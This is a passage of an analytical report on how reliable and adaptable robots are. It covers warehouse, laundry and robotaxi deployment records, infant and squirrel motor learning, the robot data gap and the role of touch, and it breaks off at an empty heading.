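Astra's pattern of failures fits fairly well with the idea that its abilities come from general training. It does well where knowledge from text and images helps, and poorly where a person would need practice, such as inserting a plug or handling objects with many-jointed fingers. But a model trained on a moderate amount of data from robots with simple grippers might have the same weaknesses. OpenAI could largely settle the question by stating whether Astra's training included robot recordings or simulators, and roughly how much. Outside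 researchers could make progress by testing Astra on a robot designed after its training ended, with an unfamiliar arrangement of joints, and comparing the results with those on a common arm.

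## The record of robots in commercial use

Commercial records are the best evidence of how reliable robots are. A warehouse robot can make thousands of attempts in a day, on whatever objects arrive, and someone has to deal with the failures, whereas a careful laboratory might run 50 trials of a task. The records are weaker evidence of general ability, because businesses choose tasks and arrange workplaces to suit their robots, and they decide which figures to publish.

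### Epoch AI's five grades

In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how far the best available robot had progressed. The lowest grade, *early research stage*, means robots have done only fragments of the task. *Significant limits in lab* means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and *validated in lab* means they have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability. *Pilot deployment* means they do real work in a small area or a narrow role. *Production deployment* requires commercial use, proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

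The review covered any type of robot except those that follow a script or that a person drives remotely. It considered reliability, speed, cost, and transfer to new places and objects, and assumed no transfer unless someone had demonstrated it.

| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Grade that fits the evidence in December |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Production for unloading boxes, less clear for filling shelves |
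| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | Pilot deployment |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Pilot for towels and napkins, validated in lab for mixed clothes |
| Cleaning a kitchen after cooking | Significant limits in lab | Significant limits in lab |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Early research stage |

The closest thing to a furniture-building robot held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. In kitchens, different robots had loaded dishwashers, wiped surfaces and put things away, but none had done the whole job. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots still fail about 88 per cent of household tasks, though any such figure depends heavily on which tasks the testers include.

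Delivery robots already serve paying customers. Wheeled robots carry meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan at about 7 km/h, Just Eat uses four-legged robots in the UK, and the drone companies Wing and Zipline deliver in a few American towns and cities. Each service covers a small zone. Rivière and Denain call the wheeled robots reliable but say the robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

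### Filling Amazon's shelves

Amazon keeps much of its stock in tall fabric shelving units, with elastic bands across each compartment to hold the contents in. Its workers put items into these compartments, a job called stowing, more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot called Vulcan that does the same work.

A person takes each item out of a crate, checks it for damage and holds back anything the robot can't handle, such as liquids. Conveyors carry the remaining items to a storage wall with 32 slots. Cameras photograph the shelves, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment and chooses an item to fit. One machine pulls the compartment's elastic bands aside. An arm then pushes the existing contents to one side with a thin aluminium plank, while belts inside its gripper feed in the new item.

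The record shows what a robot can achieve when engineers build its hardware around a single job. It is not evidence about VLAs or behaviour cloning, because engineers designed the movements, although neural networks interpret the camera images.

Human observers checked the results of 100,000 stowing attempts by Vulcan, Amazon's warehouse robot. In March 2025, Vulcan stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

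| Outcome | Share of attempts (%) | Approximate number per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9 | 224 |
| Item did not go in, and the robot kept hold of it | 9.3 | 24 |
| Something fell on the floor | 3.8 | 10 |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.8 | 2 |
| Something was damaged | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When the robot kept hold of an item, it lost some time and could try again later. The other failures, about one every five minutes, left a problem for a person to fix. Success also depended on how full the compartment was. The robot succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts when it used free space, but in only 67 per cent when it had to push other items aside.

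These results don't fit well with the production grade. Rivière and Denain's definition of the picking task requires reliability above 99 per cent, and their estimate that warehouse robots achieve this is based on interviews with roboticists. The interviewees may have had easier work in mind, such as unloading cardboard boxes, or may have counted only serious failures (Vulcan avoided damage in 99.8 per cent of attempts). Vulcan may also have improved since early 2025. But the published figures for stowing are well below the 99 per cent threshold in the review's definition.

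Reports of Vulcan's speed also differ. Inbound Logistics' *Enter* describes it as slightly faster than the average person, whereas Hudson and colleagues measured it as slightly slower. In a separate test, they found that using a model trained to predict which attempts would succeed made the robot about 7 per cent faster.

Amazon doesn't expect Vulcan to do the whole job. Barchart quotes Aaron Parness, who leads the team that built it, on what would happen if Amazon insisted on automating every stow and pick: "You would wait your entire life." The trade magazine Chain Store Age reports that Vulcan can handle about 75 per cent of item types and can ask a person for help with the rest. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* explains that the robot concentrates on the highest and lowest shelves, which saves workers from stretching and bending.

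### Why the last one per cent matters

A robot that makes 600 picks an hour with 99 per cent reliability fails six times an hour. At 99.9 per cent, it fails less than once. Suppose a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure. The number of robots that one worker can look after is at most

60 / (failures per hour × minutes per failure)

which is five robots at 99 per cent and 50 at 99.9 per cent. The real numbers would be lower, because two robots sometimes fail at once. With about 13 defects an hour, Vulcan would take up 25 minutes of somebody's time every hour if each defect took two minutes to fix.

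Making failures quicker to fix can help as much as making them rarer. When Weave Robotics' laundry robot gets stuck, a remote worker takes over. The worker spends five to ten seconds correcting the fold, according to Sacra's *Intervention decline drives Weave margins*, an investment research note. At ten seconds each, six failures an hour would take a minute of a worker's time.

Small trials can't distinguish a 99 per cent success rate from a 99.9 per cent one. If a robot succeeds 50 times out of 50, its true failure rate could still be about 6 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. A robot in commercial use that makes 600 picks an hour could reach that number in five hours.

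Robots also fail during long shifts in ways that don't show up in short trials. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that general-purpose robot models often get into states they can't recover from when they run for a long time. One such failure can end a shift in a laundry, but in most laboratory tests somebody resets the scene after each attempt, so a robot that has jammed a towel under its own arm starts again.

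### Folding towels for paying customers

Dyna Robotics, a Californian start-up, designed its first model, DYNA-1, to run for long periods. In a 24-hour test, two robot arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, reports that they folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4 per cent, at 60 per cent of human speed. That is about five failures in a day, with no human intervention. The arms folded only about one napkin every 100 seconds, which implies that the person in the comparison took about a minute for each.

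Rivière and Denain found a larger record at Monster Laundry, where Dyna's system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. The pair still graded laundry folding as validated in lab, because towels and napkins are much more uniform than the clothes in a household basket. Faisal (2026), in *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*, reports that Dyna's robots have since begun folding napkins at the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung and towels for the hotel chain Best Western. A pilot grade now seems fair for uniform items. The scale is still modest, since Dyna expects to have hundreds of robots at work by the first half of 2027.

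Other companies have reached similar results. Gobano Robotics, a French start-up, ran its robot for 18 hours on white towels in an industrial laundry and reported a 99.5 per cent success rate. DeGeurin (2026) adds in *Robots are finally folding towels* that the robot handled 68 per cent as many towels as a human worker. Gobano built the robot to notice and correct its own mistakes, a kind of recovery that skilled demonstrations tend to leave out.

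A robot with a high success rate can still leave work for people. It can finish folding a towel, for example, but leave it too crooked to use. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) compared DYNA-1 with its successor, DYNA-2, a world action model pretrained on more than a million hours of video recorded from people's point of view. Both completed 99.9 per cent of their tasks in one evaluation, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often.

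The gap between DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 was widest at a customer's site where neither model had extra training. DYNA-2's work passed the quality check 87 per cent of the time and DYNA-1's 46 per cent. At those rates, an order of 1,600 napkins would leave about 200 to refold with DYNA-2 and more than 850 with DYNA-1. The website gmagazine reports that both models pass almost every time at Dyna's own premises.

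DYNA-1, a robot already earning money, had a 99 per cent acceptance rate at Monster Laundry but 46 per cent at an unfamiliar site. The gap suggests that much of its reliability came from adapting it to each workplace. The comparison is rough, since the items and quality standards may have differed, but it is still one of the clearest signs of brittleness in the commercial record.

Dyna announced DYNA-1 with the 99.4 per cent result and published the 46 per cent figure the next year, when it had a better model to sell. The company has been open about some other failures, including an early run that produced 480 napkins in 18 hours against a target of 1,500. But *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, points out that Dyna has released no model weights or code and that it ran and scored its own tests. Outsiders can see the robots at work in restaurants,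 but they can't check how often the robots did badly at other sites.

### Humanoids and the workplaces around them

Humanoid robots have a much thinner record. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses them to insert connectors into battery packs. It claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed, which would be impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. Rivière and Denain report the claim but don't give the number of attempts or how often workers step in. If a robot made 100 connections an hour, 99 per cent reliability would mean one failure an hour on average. Six months later, The Star's *China's robots know kung fu and can scale walls* (2026) described humanoids as a technology that had "yet to prove its viability".

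Humanoid robots still need a suitable workplace. A Dairy Queen shop in Shanghai gave a dedicated workspace to a humanoid that prepares ice cream with two jointed hands. Yicai Global's *DQ Deploys Robot at 24-Hour Shop on Shanghai's Nanjing West Road* (2026) reports that the robot takes about twice as long per order as a human worker.

Other businesses design the whole room around their machines. At a Beijing noodle shop with three noodle dishes on its menu, equipment makes and boils the noodles and adds the toppings, then a robot arm passes the bowl to a delivery robot. *Robot-run noodle shop begins trial in Beijing* (Tao, 2026) reports that one or two people still work in the back, although the operator says the process needs no human help. Staff load the flour and sauces, clear the tables and pour the drinks.

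All of this is sensible engineering for the owner, but it means that the robot's success rate is partly due to the people and equipment around it. A towel-folding robot never has to find the towels in a bedroom, and Vulcan's success rate would presumably fall if nobody removed the liquids first.

Some variety remains in commercial use. A single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products, with new ones arriving all the time, so Vulcan handles far more objects than any laboratory test includes. This is good evidence that it generalises to new objects within one task and one kind of shelf, but it doesn't show whether the robot could learn a different task, such as packing a suitcase.

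In homes, where owners can't redesign everything, companies often rely on people instead. DeGeurin notes that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the home robot Neo during some of its chores. Loki Robotics says it has run eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and in offices, but Rivière and Denain report that many unusual cases required a remote operator. Few companies publish how often people control their robots, and without that number, a video of a robot doing housework is weak evidence of autonomy. Figure's home trials with Helix 2.5 are unusual because every safety intervention counted as a failure.

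### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have by far the largest public record of any robot that works among strangers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and readers can calculate the approximate crash totals from these figures.

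| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 185 | 1,025 | 82 |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 435 | 82 |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95 |

Chance affects the last row most because it counts only three serious crashes. If the expected figure of 58 is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. The record is too short to compare deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three even in 270 million miles.

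Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it must report crashes to the federal government, and a peer-reviewed paper used similar methods on the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, that paper found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates still call the company's data incomplete.

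An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. The study counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, so this reduction isn't directly comparable with the figures for injuries. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Austin was the exception, with a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo had only about 64 crashes across all four cities, so one city's result could easily be chance.

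Raw crash counts can mislead. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

### When the traffic lights went out

Waymo's cars get help that a driver new to a city would not have. They operate only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, which analysts have raised as a limitation of the safety data, according to Quartz (2026). The map records lanes, kerbs and signals, so the software can focus on moving objects. The company also decides where and when the cars operate, and can stop the service in bad conditions. In an unclear situation, a car can send a question to remote staff, who advise it while its software keeps driving.

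On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

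The calculation of how many robots one worker can look after assumes that failures happen at different times. But a power cut affects every self-driving car in the area within minutes, so a team large enough for an ordinary day can be far too small for a blackout. An average intervention rate would not reveal this problem.

That same month, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States when the bus's red lights are flashing. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem.

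Neither failure would show up clearly in crash statistics, because a car that blocks an intersection or passes a school bus without hitting a child has not crashed. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still mishandle situations that most drivers would understand.

After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars specific information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Such an update can reach the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time. But it addresses power cuts in particular, and engineers may have to find and fix the next unusual situation separately.

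## Comparisons with animals and people

A robot counts as brittle only if it fails after a change that a person would easily handle, so the definition of brittleness already compares robots with people. But people and animals also fail in some unfamiliar conditions, and where they cope well, evolution or a sense of touch often helps them. Comparing robots with them can suggest what a robot lacks, as long as both face similar problems.

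### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His essay *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes the experience behind it. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and they often failed completely. Moravec judged this much worse than a six-month-old would do.

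The usual explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine the nervous systems that animals use to see and move, but formal arithmetic is far too recent for selection to have shaped the brain for it. People find long division harder than walking because they do it with a brain that evolved for other things, whereas most of the work of walking happens outside awareness.

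In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec adds a hardware explanation. Computers do arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible, so even a weak machine can beat a person at it. But the computers in early laboratories ran only about a million instructions per second and took hours to do a serious analysis of a single image, while human vision did far more many times a second.

If computing power was the main obstacle, the gap should shrink as computers improve. It has shrunk a great deal in vision, even though recognising things by sight is an ancient skill. Walking also fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. Moravec counted mobility among the hard skills, but learned policies for walking now transfer from simulation to physical robots better than policies for almost any other skill.

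Another objection is that the paradox relies on selective examples. It contrasts tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines with tasks of the opposite kind, and leaves out the many tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Without a fair sample of tasks, a few examples can't establish that what is easy for one is generally hard for the other. Still, the pattern is easy to find in 2026. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra was far better at completing an equation than at building a tower of blocks.

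### Seventeen falls an hour

Infants get a lot of practice at moving. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), the psychologist Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reports that the team filmed more than 130 infants in a playroom and another 15 at home. It gives a daily total of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, which equals six hours at the hourly rate.

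An infant falls about once every 140 steps. More than 99 per cent of its steps succeed, but it still falls every three and a half minutes, slightly more often than Amazon's Vulcan left a problem for someone to fix. Infants can fall this often because most of their falls do no harm and they get up by themselves. A full-sized humanoid that fell 17 times an hour would soon damage itself, which is one reason engineers train walking policies in a simulator.

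The practice is also varied. The infants walked in short bursts along irregular paths, which fits the finding from robot data that variety matters more than the number of demonstrations. They also persisted with a new skill when it made them fall more often. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that new walkers fell 32 times an hour, compared with 17 for experienced crawlers of the same age. But new walkers also covered three times the distance, and the difference in falls disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each group moved.

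### Unfamiliar slopes and bending branches

To find out what infants learn from all this practice, Adolph and colleagues tested them on slopes, gaps and bridges they had never encountered. In the method described in *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008), the researchers adjusted a slope over dozens of trials to find the steepest one each infant could manage, then checked whether the infant attempted steeper ones. An experimenter walked alongside to catch infants who fell.

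In their first weeks of crawling or walking, infants plunged straight down slopes too steep for them. After some months in the same posture, they attempted safe slopes and refused risky ones, even on their first encounter with a slope. They also found other ways down, such as sliding on their bottoms or backing down feet first. Adolph concludes that they had learned how to find out, by looking and touching, whether they could keep their balance, rather than learning facts about slopes.

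Experienced walkers could also allow for changes to their bodies. Lead-weighted shoulder packs made the steepest slope they could walk down 4 or 5 degrees shallower, and the infants adjusted their choices to match. For example, an infant might attempt a 20-degree slope with a pack full of feathers but only a 16-degree one with lead. By contrast, π0 usually failed in the LIBERO-Plus simulations when its arm merely started in a different pose.

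Squirrels solve a harder version of the problem, because a branch bends more the further out they go. Walking further out shortens the gap, but the bending branch absorbs more of the squirrel's push. In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) filmed wild fox squirrels leaping from artificial branches to a narrow perch. Three branches had the same thickness but bent by different amounts, so the squirrels could not judge the stiffness by sight. On the most flexible branch they leapt early, across gaps of more than three body lengths. A model of their choices fitted best when it gave bending about six times as much weight as distance.

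Hunt and colleagues then made five squirrels leap from a thin steel beam that bent 2.9 times as much as anything in the earlier leaps. At first, the squirrels were on course to miss the perch by up to half a body length. They improved over five leaps, mainly by changing their take-off speed. None fell, even on the first attempt, because they could grab the perch and swing under or over it until they were stable.

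In a third experiment, the squirrels surprised the researchers by rolling in mid-air on longer leaps and pushing off the vertical wall of the apparatus, usually to slow down before landing. They did this on every leap to a perch a metre away at the same height or lower, and never on the shortest leaps.

These squirrels can correct a movement after a handful of attempts and rescue an attempt that starts badly, two abilities that many robot policies lack. But the experiment tested only five animals on the flexible beam. All had lived among branches, so it shows robustness within a skill they practise constantly. A squirrel's leaps would be closer to a walking policy's performance on new terrain than to a household robot's on a new chore.

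### Where animals are narrow too

The infants' judgement of risk did not transfer from one posture to another. Adolph reports that new walkers avoided a 36-degree slope when researchers placed them on their hands and knees, but tried to walk down it moments later. Nine-month-olds avoided wide gaps while sitting, a posture they had practised, but fell into them when crawling. Infants who could move sideways while holding a rail judged gaps in the rail precisely, yet stepped into 90 cm gaps in the floor. Infants took as long to learn to judge risk in the second posture as they had in the first.

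Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that new walkers stepped over the edge of a 90 cm drop in half of the trials, although experienced crawlers of the same age could tell safe drops from risky ones to within a centimetre. Warnings helped only a little. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) cites earlier work in which new walkers went over the top of a 50-degree slope in 75 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and in more than half when their mothers told them not to.

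Karasik and colleagues note an exception to this pattern: one study of the *visual cliff*, a drop covered with strong glass, found no difference between experienced crawlers and new walkers. They consider that apparatus misleading because infants soon learn that the glass will hold them and researchers can run only one useful trial. Their own adjustable drop avoids this problem, but only 10 of the 30 infants they tested on it were new walkers.

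The narrowness does not come from poor eyesight. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. They stretched out their arms to meet the surface when researchers lowered them towards the shallow side of the visual cliff, but not the deep side. They could therefore see the difference in depth, yet they showed no fear of it. Mothers report that infants begin to avoid drops two to four weeks after they start to crawl. Falls do not seem to explain the change. Anderson and colleagues suggest that moving about teaches infants to use the visual flow of their surroundings for balance, so an edge, where this flow is weaker, makes them feel unsteady.

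That reliance on vision also creates a weakness. Anderson and colleagues also describe a small room with movable walls. When the walls slide, a 13-month-old standing still on a solid floor will fall over, even though only the image has changed and the correct response is to do nothing. Something similar happens to a robot policy when someone moves its camera.

Adults have a similar weakness. In *Throwing While Looking Through Prisms* (1996), Martin, Keating and colleagues asked people to throw clay balls at a target while wearing glasses that shifted their view sideways. The throws missed to one side at first and became accurate again within a few dozen attempts. But the adjustment did not carry over to the other arm, and for most people, adjusting their overhand throws did not help with underhand throws.

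Results are more mixed in *force field* experiments, where a person moves a handle while a motor pushes the hand off course. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi showed in 1994 that people's paths straighten with practice, and that some of this learning carries over to another part of the workspace. In later experiments, people who trained only in certain directions benefited less the further a new movement's direction was from those they had practised.

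So brittleness alone does not separate robots from animals. The failures of infants who have just started walking are also easier to excuse than some robots' failures, because standing up changes an infant's muscles, balance and viewpoint all at once, whereas turning a camera by ten degrees changes very little. The clearest difference is that people adjust after an error, while most robot policies stay fixed during a test and make the hundredth attempt with the same network as the first. For example, a person wearing prism glasses who sees that they have missed a target will aim differently on the next attempt.

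This difference has begun to shrink. In one trial, Astra detected that its directions were reversed. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from Generalist, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, describes a model that can control a robot to do a task when prompted with a single human demonstration. Neither result shows steady improvement over weeks of practice, which is how infants learn to stop at the edge.

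### Walking within hours of birth

Some animals need very little practice. Aerts, Mielke and colleagues (2023) write in *Early Development of Locomotion in the Term Piglet Model* that wildebeest calves gallop with the herd within minutes of birth. They filmed 25 newborn piglets walking at their own pace during the first four days of life. After correction for body size, the length and timing of the piglets' steps stopped changing after about four hours. According to *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy*, chicks can run almost as well as adult birds without learning.

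But birth is a misleading starting point for such comparisons. *A unifying model for timing of walking onset* (2009) measured the time from conception to walking in 24 mammal species. Adult brain mass alone accounted for 94 per cent of the variation between species, and human infants started walking at about the time the model predicted. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that large hoofed animals such as sheep and elk are born at a later stage of development because they stay in the womb longer, not because their brains develop faster.

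Animals that start walking later are also born with much of what they need to walk. Kittens walk imperfectly at about 31 days and rats do not walk independently before 14 days, but *Gait Transitions in Human Infants* reports that newborns of both species can make coordinated stepping movements when supported. Brain growth may therefore determine roughly when an animal can first walk, while judging which slopes are safe takes experience. In Adolph's studies, experience predicted infants' judgement better than age did.

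In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued from such cases that animals have brains already wired for most of their behaviour, rather than learning it during their lives, and that evolution served as the equivalent of training. On this view, comparing a robot's training with an infant's first year leaves out most of what prepared the infant.

Zador also pointed out that the size of the genome limits what evolution can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. With 10¹¹ neurons in the brain, specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so listing all 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than half a million times the genome's capacity. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for building a brain. Zador called this constraint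 the *genomic bottleneck* and suggested that it may favour rules that work in many situations.

This makes evolution an imperfect match for pretraining. A policy with 7 billion parameters, such as OpenVLA, takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, nearly 20 times as much as the genome. Pretraining can store many specific images and movements in the policy, while a genome has no room for them. Training a walking policy in a simulator is a closer parallel to evolution, because the physical robot walks as soon as engineers switch it on, much as a newborn calf does. Unlike the calf's brain, however, the robot's policy usually stops learning at that point.

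In 2023, Zador and a large group of colleagues proposed an *embodied Turing test*. The original Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. To pass the embodied version, an artificial animal would have to handle the physical world as well as its living counterpart does. An artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees, for example, and an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Based on the experiment by Hunt and colleagues, such a test could measure the squirrel's landing error on a beam of unknown stiffness and how quickly that error shrinks over five leaps.

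The proposal sets a useful standard for adaptability, but a machine that passed the beaver's test could still be no more versatile than a beaver. The proposal also doesn't establish how much of an animal's success comes from its body. The later study *Free-ranging squirrels perform stable, above-branch landings* found that squirrels absorb more than 80 per cent of the energy of a landing with their front legs. A robot with weaker legs would need to land differently, no matter how good its controller was.

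### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimated how far robots lag behind language models in training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, gathered in less than a year. At that rate, developers would need 100,000 years to catch up.

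The estimate depends on a conversion from text to time. At 250 words a minute without a break, 100,000 years of reading is about 13 trillion words, a plausible size for a large model's training text. The figure for robots, one year, is 8,766 hours, which is close to the 10,000 hours of data used to train π0.

Collection has sped up enormously since then. The table converts some reported totals into years of continuous recording.

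| Dataset | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, manipulation data | 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist, data for GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna, video for DYNA-2 | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Figure's Index, growth per day | 50,000 | 5.7 |

At Figure's rate, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 48 years, or less if the rate keeps rising. But Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's motor commands, and the last three rows consist mostly or entirely of recordings of people. Goldberg doubted that engineers could extract precise finger movements from ordinary video, and thought simulated contact between objects was too inaccurate to supply the missing data.

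Goldberg proposes putting robots to work using a mixture of learning and conventional engineering, then training on the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels, so Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach. The data are real and plentiful, but they come from a narrow task, and the studies of data variety suggest that a few weeks of data from other workplaces would add more than another year of parcel sorting.

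Developers disagree about how much the gap matters now. Generalist declared in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics was "no longer limited by data" once the company had 270,000 hours of it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* still describes the shortage of varied, high-quality recordings as a fundamental challenge. Its model used about ten times as many hours of data as π0 and raised the best average score on RoboDojo from 13 to 20, which is still low.

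Robots can now learn from more hours of experience than a young child has had. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 3,650 waking hours by the first birthday, roughly a third of π0's robot data. GEN-1's half a million hours are about what a person experiences in 86 years of 16-hour days, so if hours of experience were all that mattered, it should be as good with its hands as an active person of that age.

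Hours are a poor unit for comparing infants' experience with robots', though, for several reasons besides evolution. An infant chooses what to do next and feels the result, while a network trained on recordings learns from somebody else's choices and their results. All of the infant's experience comes from one body, so every fall teaches it about its own legs. Recordings from thousands of people are far more varied, but a robot has to adapt the movements to its own arms and fingers.

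Using the 100,000-year figure as a target also assumes that a capable robot needs as much physical data as a language model needs text. Children's brains need far less, and pretraining on web images already reduces the amount robots need. Nobody knows how much is enough, so the gap is better evidence that robot data were scarce in 2025 than of how long general-purpose robots will take to develop.

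### Lighting a match with numb fingers

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that video lacks touch, so even a million hours of it could leave out something essential. The essay responded to Figure and Tesla, which had both announced plans to train humanoids on video of people at work. Brooks founded several robot companies and now develops wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

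The essay's evidence includes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies human touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn another the right way round. She eventually succeeds, but takes about four times as long.

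A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip, so a person can tighten the grip before the object visibly moves. Muscles and tendons add information about force, and video does not directly record any of these signals.

Brooks also doubts that more data will solve the problem, as it did for speech, images and text. In all three cases, engineers first put the raw signal into a form suited to learning. Speech systems divide sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that keep what a listener needs. Image networks detect the same pattern wherever it appears, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Engineers have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch, so they don't yet know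 which parts of the signal a network needs. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

The match experiment shows that touch matters to people, but its implications for robots are less clear. The woman had always handled things with feeling in her fingertips and suddenly had to do without it. A policy trained without touch from the start may learn to rely on visual signs, such as the way a cloth creases under a finger. The woman also managed to light the match in 28 seconds, and a robot that slow would still be useful.

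Some tasks have turned out to need less touch than experts thought. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of challenges for humanoids, which includes cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Holson was surprised when Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key without force sensing, although they were far from reliable across the challenges.

In April 2026, Generalist reported that GEN-1 averaged 99 per cent success on tasks including folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. Its previous model averaged 64 per cent, and a version without pretraining averaged 19 per cent. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. In one run, the robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times without human help. These results are strong evidence that robots can learn some fine manipulation mainly from recordings of people.

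GEN-1 is weaker evidence against Brooks than it may look, because the recordings came from devices people wore while working, not from ordinary video. Generalist itself criticises remote control for its lack of force feedback, which it says makes demonstrations slower and less fluid. The company also chose the tasks, and acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99 per cent on every task it has tried.

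Figure's results a year after the essay test the claim about touch more directly, because Brooks had singled out the company's plan. Pretraining on recordings of people made Helix 2.5 much better at folding towels. But towels are a forgiving case, as Holson had already explained. A robot can pinch and pull them, check its grip by sight and be off by a centimetre or more without spoiling the result. Lighting a match or fastening a small button would be a much better test.

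The tests that added touch to Astra's inputs support a milder version of Brooks's argument. Touch clearly helped with tasks such as plugging in an HDMI cable, although Astra had no special training in using touch. Brooks would probably expect more from a system trained on touch data from the start, and he points to an MIT device that might supply such data. The device attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove, so that the robot's fingers copy the wearer's while the sensors record what the robot's fingers touch.

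### A person at the controls

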